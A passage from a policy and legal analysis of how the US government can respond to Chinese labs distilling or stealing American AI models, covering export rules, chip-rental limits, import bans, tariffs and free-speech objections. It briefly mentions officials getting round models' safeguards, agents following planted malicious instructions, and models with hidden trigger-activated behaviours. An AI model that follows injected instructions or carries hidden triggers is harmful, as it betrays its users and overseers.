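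Withdrawing the rule probably did little to weaken protection against theft. Leading developers don't want to send their best weights to China, and thieves would ignore a licence requirement. In the copied-weights example, prosecutors could have brought an extra charge under the rule without having to prove a trade secret. The rule's security conditions might have mattered more, because they would have required some developers to protect weights stored abroad.

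Unpublished weights of American models are still subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as ordinary technology. A developer needs a licence to give them to a company on the Entity List, but often doesn't need one to give them to a company in China that isn't on the list.

### Making cloud companies check their customers

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. He relied on IEEPA and the national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. Commerce published a detailed proposal three years later. It would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.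 The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

Commerce wrote that proposal for rented servers, on which customers run their own software. It probably would not have covered the reseller's accounts with the developer, because a customer who only sends prompts to a finished model doesn't rent a server. A new rule could cover those accounts, but identity checks detect false names more easily than they detect people signing up on someone else's behalf. The reseller could pay people in its own country to open accounts with their real passports, and the developer could then learn what the accounts were for only from the prompts.

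Checks would still make each replacement account slower and more expensive to open, which matters to a business that constantly loses accounts. They would also give investigators a real person to question.

BIS has found it easier to impose checks on companies whose purchases need its approval. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. The recipient must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS can demand this of a company in China because it can block the sale, but it will find it harder to verify that the company carries out the checks.

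### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department directed it to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

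Chow calls the measure the first export control to target specific AI models, which suggests that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than emergency powers. Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company that a particular item now needs a licence without publishing a rule. BIS used such letters in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Covering employees also fits export law, because staff who handle a model's code or weights could receive a deemed export.

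The part about customers is harder to justify, because they only received answers from a hosted model, and BIS had not traditionally regarded that as an export of the software. Anthropic might have had a good argument that Commerce had exceeded its own regulations, but export decisions are largely exempt from ordinary court review, and the company complied within hours.

American customers lost access to the models too. Anthropic said it had to disable them for everyone "to ensure compliance". A developer may know a customer's billing address but not the nationality of each employee who uses the account. Even Mythos 5's partners, whom Anthropic had chosen individually, lost access.

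The shutdown appears to have lasted less than three weeks, if Moonshot's Randy Xian was right that Fable became public on 1 July.

Commerce imposed the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, not because of distillation. But it shows what a ban on foreign access can achieve against a distilling lab. Nobody could collect answers from Fable while it was off, but Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and Alibaba's campaign against Claude, which Anthropic dates from May to July, continued throughout.

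### The November rule on rented chips

In its rule of 16 November 2026, BIS restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but not model answers. These companies had a strong reason to rent because, since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). However, a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese lab.

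BIS relied on the 2018 act to issue the rule without advance notice or public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

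#### Which data centres need a licence

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so a Chinese lab can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS will review applications case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them.

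"Large" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips with the same rating for about two months to train its V3 model in 2024. With 760, training would have taken about five months.

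Today's leading models need far more computing power than V3 did, so the threshold is a serious obstacle to training one from scratch. It is much less of an obstacle to distillation, because a lab that already has a capable model can fine-tune it on collected answers with far fewer chips.

BIS counts data centres together if they are connected so that they share work as a single system, so renting 700 chips in each of several connected sites would not get around the limit. The EAR's usual allowance for foreign-made goods with a small share of American content doesn't apply either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will add up the capacity of several sites.

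BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, depending on how the data centre will use them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research company SemiAnalysis, describes the rule slightly inaccurately as treating remote access as an export. For chips already abroad, BIS can rely on an EAR definition under which a change of use within a foreign country counts as a transfer. On this view, if a cloud company in Malaysia reassigns a hall of servers from a German carmaker to Alibaba, it has transferred the chips without moving them.

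A data centre operator could argue that this goes beyond the statute. It could cite Representative Michael Lawler, who told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access and introduced a bill to extend them. The House has passed the bill, according to WDBO's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But data centre operators, like chip makers, have little reason to make this argument in court.

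Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which would threaten their supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal "significant but contestable".

#### Who must identify users

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Data centres must find out who uses their computers, because the rule also covers indirect access.

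The tenant that signs a contract with a data centre may not be the company using the chips. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The data centre's owner could truthfully name Speedmatrix as its customer and still be supplying Alibaba.

BIS has a better chance of finding the user of a large block of rented chips than a model's developer has of identifying a reseller's client. Such a block costs millions of dollars a month to rent, and few companies can use one, while a reseller's account may look like any other programmer's.

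#### The five countries

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports (monthly, according to Stan). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. This keeps more of the chips with companies directly subject to US law, but local competitors will probably see it as protectionism.

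BIS also says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and that it may restrict their exports to the United States, downgrade their status under the export rules or put companies there on the Entity List. The Business Times reported that month that Malaysia planned to alert its data centres about firms on US blacklists.

BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. It also gave chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design is not an advanced AI chip, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own AI chips made abroad.

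#### What remains open

The largest gap is in the United States. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in the country. Commerce has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres under both Biden and Trump, according to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). The government could close this gap with the kind of customer checks it proposed in 2024, or with an order under IEEPA. However, it has some reason to leave the gap open for now, because investigators can obtain records from an American data centre far more easily than from one abroad.

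A lab can also stay below the threshold, use Chinese chips or train on smuggled ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, more power than a large nuclear reactor produces. It expects Chinese labs to train more of their models at home and run them in foreign data centres. Neither part of the rule would help much against the company in the copied-weights example, because it runs the model on chips it already owns.

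### Signs of an effect

People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, The Business Times reports.

That is a large effect, but the forecast assumes a complete loss of access. A lab can still rent smaller blocks of chips, and BIS may license some of the larger ones, so the rule as written should slow Moonshot less. The sources were also anonymous, and a company in Moonshot's position might have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning help from Beijing or patience from investors.

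Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and an index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. The price could have fallen for reasons other than the rule, such as new supply, but the cancelled contracts suggest that suppliers expect BIS to enforce it.

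This evidence does not yet show that the rule has made any Chinese model worse or delayed its release. Existing contracts can run until February, and a lab that has already finished the most compute-intensive part of its training may not be affected until it trains its next model.

### Separating chip limits from the distillation crackdown

The US government has made computing power harder for Chinese labs to rent, and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. When a Chinese lab is delayed, it is hard to tell which of these was responsible, because distillation can partly replace computing power. A lab that can train on good answers needs less trial and error of its own. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026), another account of the Reuters review of Chinese documents, describes companies that write software to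 automate distillation and employ specialists to prepare the results for training.

Foreign labs may respond to stricter chip limits by distilling US models more, and to better defences against distillation by renting more chips. Tightening both at once could delay them by more than the sum of the delays from each measure alone, because each removes a way of coping with the other.

Zhipu had planned to release its delayed flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. The chip rule took effect only on the 19th, so it is unlikely to have caused most of the original delay. This fits the account of the person who told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were partly to blame and that the rule could add to the delay, but both explanations come from this one source.

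The kind of setback may also indicate its cause. A lab short of chips would probably postpone its largest models and release smaller ones. A lab short of answers from American models might still release models on time, but they would improve less at the skills it used to copy, such as programming. Zhipu postponed GLM-5.5 and released the much smaller GLM-5.4, which looks more like the result of a chip shortage. But GLM-5.5 may have needed more distilled data as well as more chips, so this doesn't rule out the explanation Reuters heard.

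After February it will be harder still to separate the two, because nearly every lab that distils American models also wants American chips.

### Selling training data to Chinese labs

Chinese labs can also openly buy training data from Americans. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) writes that US companies build data that ends up in Chinese models, and argues that the government can stop the sales under existing law. He points to specialist suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which hire doctors, programmers and other experts to write difficult problems, solve them and grade a model's attempts.

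A ban on selling this access would be much easier to enforce than a ban on distillation. The seller is an American company with a contract, an invoice and a named customer, so officials would not have to trace thousands of false accounts. They would also not have to decide whether anyone had stolen anything.

The legal basis for restricting sales of data sets depends on the product. IEEPA's exemption for information probably doesn't cover a custom data set ordered by a lab, because OFAC's rule excludes material that doesn't exist when the parties make the deal. The exemption is more likely to cover a finished data set sold to many customers. BIS could instead try to treat unpublished data sets as technology for developing AI models and require a licence for them. That would be a new use of the EAR, but easier to justify than requiring a licence for a chatbot's answers, because the buyer receives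 a complete file made for training.

The policy case for banning these sales is less clear. These labs are paying for what they use, which is what American officials say they want instead of distillation. If Washington banned the sales, some labs would hire their own experts or buy from suppliers in other countries, and others would have more reason to collect answers from Claude. CNAS found that China's expert data industry is less developed than America's, so a ban might hurt the labs for a while. It would make most sense once defences against distillation were strong enough to stop labs from switching to it.

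### The burden on lawful users

Each of these measures relies on suppliers treating their customers with suspicion, though most customers have done nothing wrong. Identity checks cost a large cloud company little per customer, but they are a significant expense for a small one. They also require people to hand over passport and payment details, which criminals may steal. Some users, such as dissidents and journalists, have good reasons not to identify themselves.

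The November rule affects Chinese companies because of where they are based, whatever they do with the chips. A drug company in Shanghai that rents 1,000 H100s in Singapore to study proteins needs its supplier to hold a licence, just as an AI lab would. BIS exempted shopping recommendations but not medicine or weather forecasting. Companies in the five countries must wait for licences even if they have no Chinese customers.

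The developers' own defences can also inconvenience honest customers. Hiding a model's reasoning, for example, makes the model harder to copy, but customers then find it harder to check how the model reached an answer.

The June order was the bluntest of these measures, and its harm may outlast the shutdown. Hospitals and banks outside the United States now know that the US government can remove an American model within hours over a problem that has nothing to do with them. Some will keep a second supplier. Downloaded open-weight models make good backups because they keep running whatever their developer's government decides, and many of the best are Chinese.

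## Tariffs, import bans and limits on Chinese models in the US

Export listings, sanctions and access rules restrict what a Chinese lab can get from Americans, and the US government can also restrict what the lab supplies to them. A company that copied an American model may want to sell products built on it in the United States, where several agencies have power over what foreigners sell. But Congress wrote most of the laws that grant this power for physical goods, and an AI model can enter the country without passing through customs.

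### Import bans under section 337

Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 forbids unfair methods of competition and unfair acts in importing "articles" if they destroy or substantially injure an American industry, or threaten to. An American company complains to the International Trade Commission, and an administrative law judge hears the evidence. If the company wins, the commission can issue an exclusion order, which US customs officers enforce at the border, according to Mondaq. It can also order sellers to stop selling goods already in the country, according to Practical Law's *Expert Q&A on AI and Section 337 Investigations* (2025). The commission can't award damages. The president has 60 days to overrule an order on policy grounds.

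#### Railway wheels made with stolen secrets

The commission can exclude goods even if they were made with trade secrets stolen abroad. Amsted, an American maker of cast steel railway wheels, had licensed a secret manufacturing process to a Chinese foundry called Datong. A Chinese rival, TianRui, tried and failed to get a licence in 2005, then hired nine of Datong's employees, eight of whom had signed confidentiality agreements. Some of TianRui's specifications contained the same typing errors as Datong's documents. A judge found that TianRui had misappropriated 128 trade secrets, and the commission banned the wheels.

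TianRui appealed, arguing that American law didn't apply to secrets disclosed in China. The Federal Circuit, which reviews the commission's decisions, disagreed in *TianRui Group v. International Trade Commission* (2011). It held that the presumption against extraterritoriality did not apply, partly because section 337 governs importation, which always involves another country. Amsted had stopped using the process in its American foundries, but the court found it sufficient that the imported wheels would take sales from wheels Amsted made by a different process.

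This reasoning fits the test the Supreme Court later set in *RJR Nabisco* fairly well, since the importing happens at the US border.

#### Dental files sent from Pakistan

Four years later, the Federal Circuit decided what counts as an "article". ClearCorrect made plastic aligners that straighten teeth. Its American company scanned models of a patient's teeth and sent the scans to an affiliate in Pakistan, which designed each stage of the treatment and sent back the design files. The American company 3D-printed new models from those files and moulded the aligners around them. The commission found that this infringed a competitor's patents and ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files.

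In *ClearCorrect Operating v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Federal Circuit reversed that decision. Relying heavily on dictionaries from the 1910s to the 1930s, it held that "articles" means "material things" and does not include electronic transmissions. It noted that ClearCorrect's files had not arrived on a compact disk or thumb drive. In *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC* (2016), the full court refused to rehear the case, and judges who supported the refusal wrote that it was Congress's job to adapt the law to new technology.

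#### A downloaded model and a robot

Section 337 therefore does not cover models that Americans download, or answers they receive over the internet from a server in China. Fues and Garg (2026), in *AI And Section 337 Investigations*, agree that the commission generally lacks authority over standalone AI software, and expect its AI cases to concern hardware such as smartphones, wearables and car sensors. Model weights shipped on a hard drive would probably count as an article, but a lab has no reason to ship them that way.

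Suppose instead that the company with the copied weights sells Americans an office robot that contains the model. The robot is an article, and under *TianRui* the commission can consider how the company got the model. The commission also acts on the goods, so it doesn't need personal jurisdiction over their maker. A company that bought the file from a foreign broker might be outside an American court's jurisdiction but could still lose its shipments. The developer could also get evidence by buying a robot and comparing its weights with those of the original model.

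A leading model fills several terabytes, so a real company would more likely give the robot a smaller model trained on the copied model's answers, or have it consult a server in China. Comparing weights directly would not work for the smaller model. If the robot relied on a server, the imported goods would be ordinary hardware, and the developer would have to persuade the commission that the robot itself was connected to the theft.

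If a device contains a distilled model, as in the reseller example, the developer again faces the problem that its model's answers may not be trade secrets. But "unfair acts" is a broader term, and the commission has heard complaints under it about false advertising and antitrust violations. A developer could argue that getting the answers through thousands of false accounts was itself unfair, though nobody appears to have tried this for distillation.

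Tying a theft to particular imports is also difficult. In 2016 U.S. Steel asked the commission to ban Chinese steel, alleging that hackers had stolen its plans for an advanced alloy and passed them to a Chinese rival. It withdrew that claim in February 2017, before the commission ruled on it. An investigation usually takes about a year and a half, during which a lab like Moonshot would normally release about three major models.

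### Section 301 tariffs

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 targets foreign governments. The US Trade Representative (USTR) investigates a government's acts, policies or practices, consults that government and takes public comments. If the USTR finds that the conduct is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce, it can impose tariffs on the country's goods, or fees or restrictions on its services.

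The main precedent for using tariffs against model theft is the 2018 case over China's technology practices. The Office of the US Trade Representative found that the Chinese government pressed American companies to hand over technology in return for access to its market, set unfair licensing terms, directed purchases of American technology companies, and supported hacking into American companies' networks. The office estimated that this did at least $50 billion of harm a year, and put a 25% tariff on about $50 billion of Chinese imports. The dispute escalated until American tariffs covered most of what China sold to the United States.

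In a January 2020 agreement, China promised to protect trade secrets better and to stop forcing companies to transfer technology. USTR concluded in a 2024 review that China had dropped some of its practices but continued others, including theft by hacking. The original tariffs still apply. In October 2026 USTR continued them at the request of American businesses, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*.

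The finding on hacking would be a good template for a case about copied weights, if USTR could show that the Chinese government supported the intruder. The finding fits distillation less well, because the labs are mostly private and American agencies say only that Beijing was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

USTR could instead accuse China of failing to stop the labs, since the statute treats inadequate protection of intellectual property as unreasonable. Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026) reports that USTR has a similar case open against Vietnam and must decide by 28 February 2027 whether Vietnam's enforcement warrants a response. But no American court has held that distillation is illegal, so China could fairly reply that the United States is accusing it of not enforcing a rule the United States has not yet adopted.

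Even if a case succeeded, the tariff would hurt companies not involved in the theft, because American importers would pay it and Chinese makers of furniture and electronics would lose orders. Moonshot and DeepSeek sell Americans almost no goods, and a percentage tariff on a free download would be zero. Alibaba is more exposed because Chinese merchants use its marketplaces to sell abroad. Against the other labs, the tariff would work only if Beijing cared enough about it to restrain them.

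Restrictions on services would be more precise, because USTR could apply them to the paid access that Chinese labs sell to American customers. USTR has used section 301 for more than tariffs. It imposed fees on ships tied to Chinese shipbuilding, but has suspended the fees until 9 January 2027 while it negotiates with Beijing.

### Tariffs after the Supreme Court's ruling

Until February 2026, the president could have tried to impose tariffs over model theft far more quickly by declaring an emergency under IEEPA. President Trump used the act this way in 2025, first over illegal drugs and then over the trade deficit. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

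IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, and the government argued that this includes imposing tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a 6–3 majority that the word does not usually include taxing. He noted that the act lists eight other verbs, such as "investigate" and "prohibit", and that none of them covers raising revenue. The act also uses "regulate" for exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that only three justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for actions of great economic or political importance.

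Under the ruling, the president can still use IEEPA to respond to model theft by banning all imports from a Chinese lab, but can't charge even a 10% duty on them. The government argued that the power to ban imports should include the lesser power to tax them, but the Court replied that tariffs "are different in kind, not degree" from the act's other powers.

Besides section 301, the president can turn to two main statutes:

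- Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security, after an investigation by the Commerce Department.
- Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days, to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems.

Section 122 has no sensible connection to AI models, although Trump used it for general tariffs straight after the ruling. Section 232 is more useful. According to Mayer Brown (2026), Trump imposed a 25% tariff under section 232 on 14 January 2026, a day after the Commerce Department relaxed its licensing policy for chips such as Nvidia's H200. The tariff covers a narrow group of advanced chips, including some that pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. It makes those chips more expensive for Chinese labs, whether or not they have distilled American models.

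The administration has been rebuilding its other tariffs step by step. In July, duties of 10% to 12.5% over forced labour began on 60 trading partners, according to Main Street Independent's *Trump administration plans second tariff step over industrial subsidies* (2026). In November USTR (2026) found under section 301 that 14 economies, including China, were unfairly producing more manufactured goods than the market needed. It proposed a 20% tariff on China, which could take effect in January after public comment, according to IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) reports that this would raise total tariffs on some Chinese products above 40%.

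None of this concerns AI models. If USTR added a tariff over distillation to the existing ones, Beijing might reasonably doubt that stopping Chinese labs from distilling US models would reduce the total tariffs by much.

### Executive Order 13873

The Entity List covers exports, so it does not stop Americans from buying a listed company's products. Lowe's *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking* gives the example of Apple, which has been looking into buying memory chips from YMTC, a Chinese company that has been on the list since 2022.

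The Commerce Department can also restrict such purchases under Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019. The order lets it forbid or set conditions on deals in information and communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a group that includes China. Commerce must find that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk to the United States, but it doesn't have to prove theft. The rules cover using software as well as buying it, and they explicitly include hosting applications for consumers to download.

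Commerce first used the power to ban a company's products in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It banned new sales from July and software updates from the end of September, and Kaspersky closed its American business. Customers could legally keep the program, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates on new viruses. A downloaded model keeps working as well as it did on the first day, even without updates, although newer models will eventually outperform it.

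The department can also regulate a whole category of technology. In January 2025 it issued a rule that bars certain Chinese and Russian software from internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. A similar rule could keep Chinese models out of power stations or hospitals without banning them everywhere.

The order has two legal weaknesses. It rests on IEEPA, whose exemption for information helped TikTok and may protect a downloaded model too. It also applies only to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and a lab that has given its model away may have little interest left in the copies.

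A device is easier to ban. Lowe writes that the ban can be extended once Commerce has made a decision under the order, because the Federal Communications Commission can then put the company on its Covered List. New equipment on that list can't get the approval that phones, routers and other radio devices need before going on sale in the United States.

As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department does not appear to have used the order against an AI model.

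### Bans on government use

The government can most easily restrict Chinese models by not using them itself. In January 2025 the Navy told its staff not to use DeepSeek, and the Commerce Department and several states soon barred it from government devices. A defence law passed that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Zhou counts such bans, along with technical defences, among the measures Washington has chosen instead of a general ban.

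Some restrictions now extend to contractors. Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, as Lowe notes, so from June 2027 the limit on indirect purchases will cover products that contain their components. A contractor that builds its document-search software on Alibaba's Qwen model may have to replace Qwen, even if it runs the model on its own computers, depending on whether officials decide that free weights are a "component". Many companies will probably remove Chinese models rather than risk losing a contract.

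Universities may face similar doubts. In March 2026 the Pentagon began requiring recipients of research money to certify that they would not spend it on collaborating with organisations on about ten government lists, or on using those organisations' equipment. In May the White House budget office proposed a comparable condition for federal grants in general. Downloading a model published by a listed lab is not obviously collaboration, but fixing bugs with the lab's engineers might be.

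These bans protect government data and systems, and officials can impose them without evidence of theft. The bans put little pressure on Chinese labs, which earn almost nothing from the US government.

### Why open weights escape

Import and technology laws work best when a foreign company sends Americans a product, receives money for it, or has to keep supplying something. A lab that publishes its weights does none of these after the first upload.

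| Measure | Device with the model inside | Paid answers from a server in China | Weights downloaded free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 337 import ban | Possible, if the developer proves an unfair act | No | No |
| Tariff | Yes, but the importer pays | No, though section 301 allows limits on services | No |
| Order 13873 | Yes | Probably | Doubtful in law and hard to enforce |
| Ban on government use | Yes, for agencies and some contractors | Yes, for the same users | Yes, for the same users |

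American businesses may already depend on a Chinese model by the time officials act against it. TechCentral.ie reports that Coinbase and Shopify have used Chinese models such as Qwen 3, Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2 to cut costs, and that the AI start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek. American cloud companies also host copies of Chinese models, so a customer can use one while paying only American companies and sending no data to China.

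Tom's Hardware argues that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible. This is true for individuals, because a programmer can keep a copy on a home computer or download one from a website in Europe without customs officers seeing it.

If Commerce made it illegal to host or use Kimi, however, the big cloud companies and banks would probably remove it within days, because their lawyers would insist. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that the developer of a published model loses control of it, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A ban at such a chokepoint could drive Chinese models out of most regulated American businesses, but it would not make Kimi's developer return anything or stop collecting Claude's answers.

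Companies can also alter an open model until its origin is unclear. If an American start-up trained Kimi further on legal documents and sold the result under its own name, officials would have to decide whether it was still a Chinese model, and how much retraining would make it American. A ban that covered every model derived from a Chinese one would include many American products, but a ban on only the lab's original files would be easy to avoid.

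The company in the copied-weights example would probably not publish its model, because that would give away both the weights it had worked to obtain and evidence of the theft. It would have to sell answers or devices, which the law can restrict more easily. The measures in the table are therefore somewhat better suited to weight theft than to the distillation campaigns that prompted the debate.

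### The argument over restricting Chinese models

In July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios reported that the administration was reviving its push to ban Chinese models on security grounds. Tom's Hardware says sources close to the administration described several earlier attempts to curb these models in the United States. Fedasiuk thinks the debate has split Washington into two camps. One wants to ban or restrict the models on American infrastructure, citing theft among other reasons. The other, led by software engineers who use the models, warns about the harm restrictions would do and maintains that nothing improper has happened to American intellectual property.

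**The security case.** Chinese labs' own apps can send users' data to China. A business that runs the weights on its own computers avoids that risk, but the model itself may still be unsafe. In September 2025 a US government testing centre found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A developer could also hide a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, and ordinary testing might never reveal it.

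Poor resistance to malicious instructions is a good reason to keep an unexamined model away from a power grid, but a weaker reason to stop a shop from using one to sort customer emails. Buyers can test for this weakness whatever country a model comes from, and other Chinese models may do better than DeepSeek's did in 2025.

One argument for keeping a rival's model out of the American market is that the rival built it partly by theft. A developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, a rival copies some of its abilities through fake accounts, and the developer's customers leave for the cheaper product. Blocking that product would protect the developer's income, even if it did nothing to stop the copying.

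Officials would have trouble deciding which models to exclude. To ban only models built on unauthorised distillation, they would have to prove what each model was trained on, and there is little public evidence that Moonshot used Fable's answers to build K3. Banning all Chinese models would not require that proof, but it would also punish labs that nobody has accused.

American companies that use Chinese models object that restrictions would penalize them for someone else's wrongdoing. They chose the models for their low price and because running them on private computers keeps confidential data in-house. Fedasiuk reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. The investor Bill Gurley argued that treating open models as a danger that requires licensing goes against the free-market principles behind American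 innovation. Huang has an interest in the outcome because he sells chips to people who run open models, much as Anthropic has an interest in limiting its competitors.

The users' argument about cost is stronger than their claim that nothing improper happened, which is hard to reconcile with the account records Anthropic has described. Fedasiuk objects to the fraud, not to distillation itself, and credits the administration with roughly the same approach because officials have supported open-source software while threatening to punish covert extraction. The government could also make a ban less tempting by supporting good American open-weight models, which would give companies an alternative to Chinese ones. Zhou describes such support as part of Washington's emerging response.

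### The free speech objection

A Chinese lab has no free speech rights under the US Constitution when it acts abroad, but Americans who publish, study or use its model do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A researcher who wanted to download Kimi could cite that case to claim a right to receive information from foreigners.

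Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can't read weights as they read source code, but researchers publish and study them. A ban on hosting would stop Americans from sharing weights with each other.

If a court did apply the First Amendment, the outcome would depend largely on the government's reasons for the ban. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025 mainly because the app could give China access to data about 170 million American users. That reason would support limits on the Chinese labs' own apps, but not on weights that run on an American computer and send no data elsewhere. Preventing fraud or sabotage would be a legitimate reason, but the government would still have to show that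 the ban did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Judges would be far more suspicious if officials said they wanted to protect Americans from the model's views on Taiwan.

A rule that kept untested models out of power stations would probably survive such a challenge. A ban on downloading models would be much harder to defend, especially if the government had evidence of theft against only one or two of the labs covered by the ban.

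## Choosing the order of measures, and what Congress might require

Keeping Chinese models out of power stations or government offices protects Americans, but it gives a lab little reason to stop distilling. To change a lab's behavior, an administration has to combine listings, sanctions and access rules, and decide which to use first. Congress may make part of that decision, because members of both parties have written bills that would order officials to investigate distillation and name the companies responsible. The Senate version would also order officials to punish those companies.

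### A plan in three phases

In March 2026, a month after Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, Just Security published a plan for increasing the pressure on them step by step. Commerce would begin by putting the three labs on the Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse licences. A narrow exception would let Americans keep discussing AI safety with them.

In the second phase, the president would declare an emergency under IEEPA and issue a limited sanctions order. The order would bar American cloud companies from renting computing power to the listed labs for training. The Treasury could freeze the property of resellers and of individual executives and researchers, but would not yet freeze the labs' own. Officials would also try to add the labs to the two lists of companies linked to the Chinese military.

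If the labs still did not change, the Treasury would freeze their property too. It could then threaten to do the same to foreign cloud companies that kept serving them and to anyone who diverted American chips to them.

The plan leaves the freeze until last for two reasons. First, Beijing treats the leading labs as national champions and might retaliate by cutting off critical minerals, and the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Second, an early freeze would use Washington's strongest threat before the labs had been told how to avoid it. Just Security therefore recommends that officials base each step on documented conduct rather than rivalry with China, and announce what a lab must do to have the pressure lifted.

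That last promise would be hard to keep because removing a company from the Entity List takes a unanimous vote, so one department could block a deal the others had made with Moonshot. The president would have to get every department's agreement before making the offer.

A warning also gives a lab time to buy chips and move money before the next step. The lab can't prepare as well for losing access to American models, because any answers it has stored from them soon go out of date. Warning first therefore weakens a later crackdown on resellers less than it weakens a later ban on chip sales.

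The plan orders measures from mildest to harshest, not by where distillation is easiest to disrupt. A listed lab can still get a model's answers through a reseller, and officials can no longer threaten to list Zhipu, which has been on the list since January 2025. They could instead start with the resellers, perhaps under the existing cyber sanctions order. Beijing would probably object less to that than to a measure against DeepSeek. But the labs might find new resellers and conclude that Washington was afraid to act against them directly.

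This gradual approach does not suit the copied-weights example. A distilling lab can stop, but the company with the weights already has what it wanted and could use a warning period to sell copies. The government would do better to use its strongest measures immediately. It could offer to lift them if the company deleted the file, but nobody could check whether the company had kept another copy.

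### The House and Senate bills

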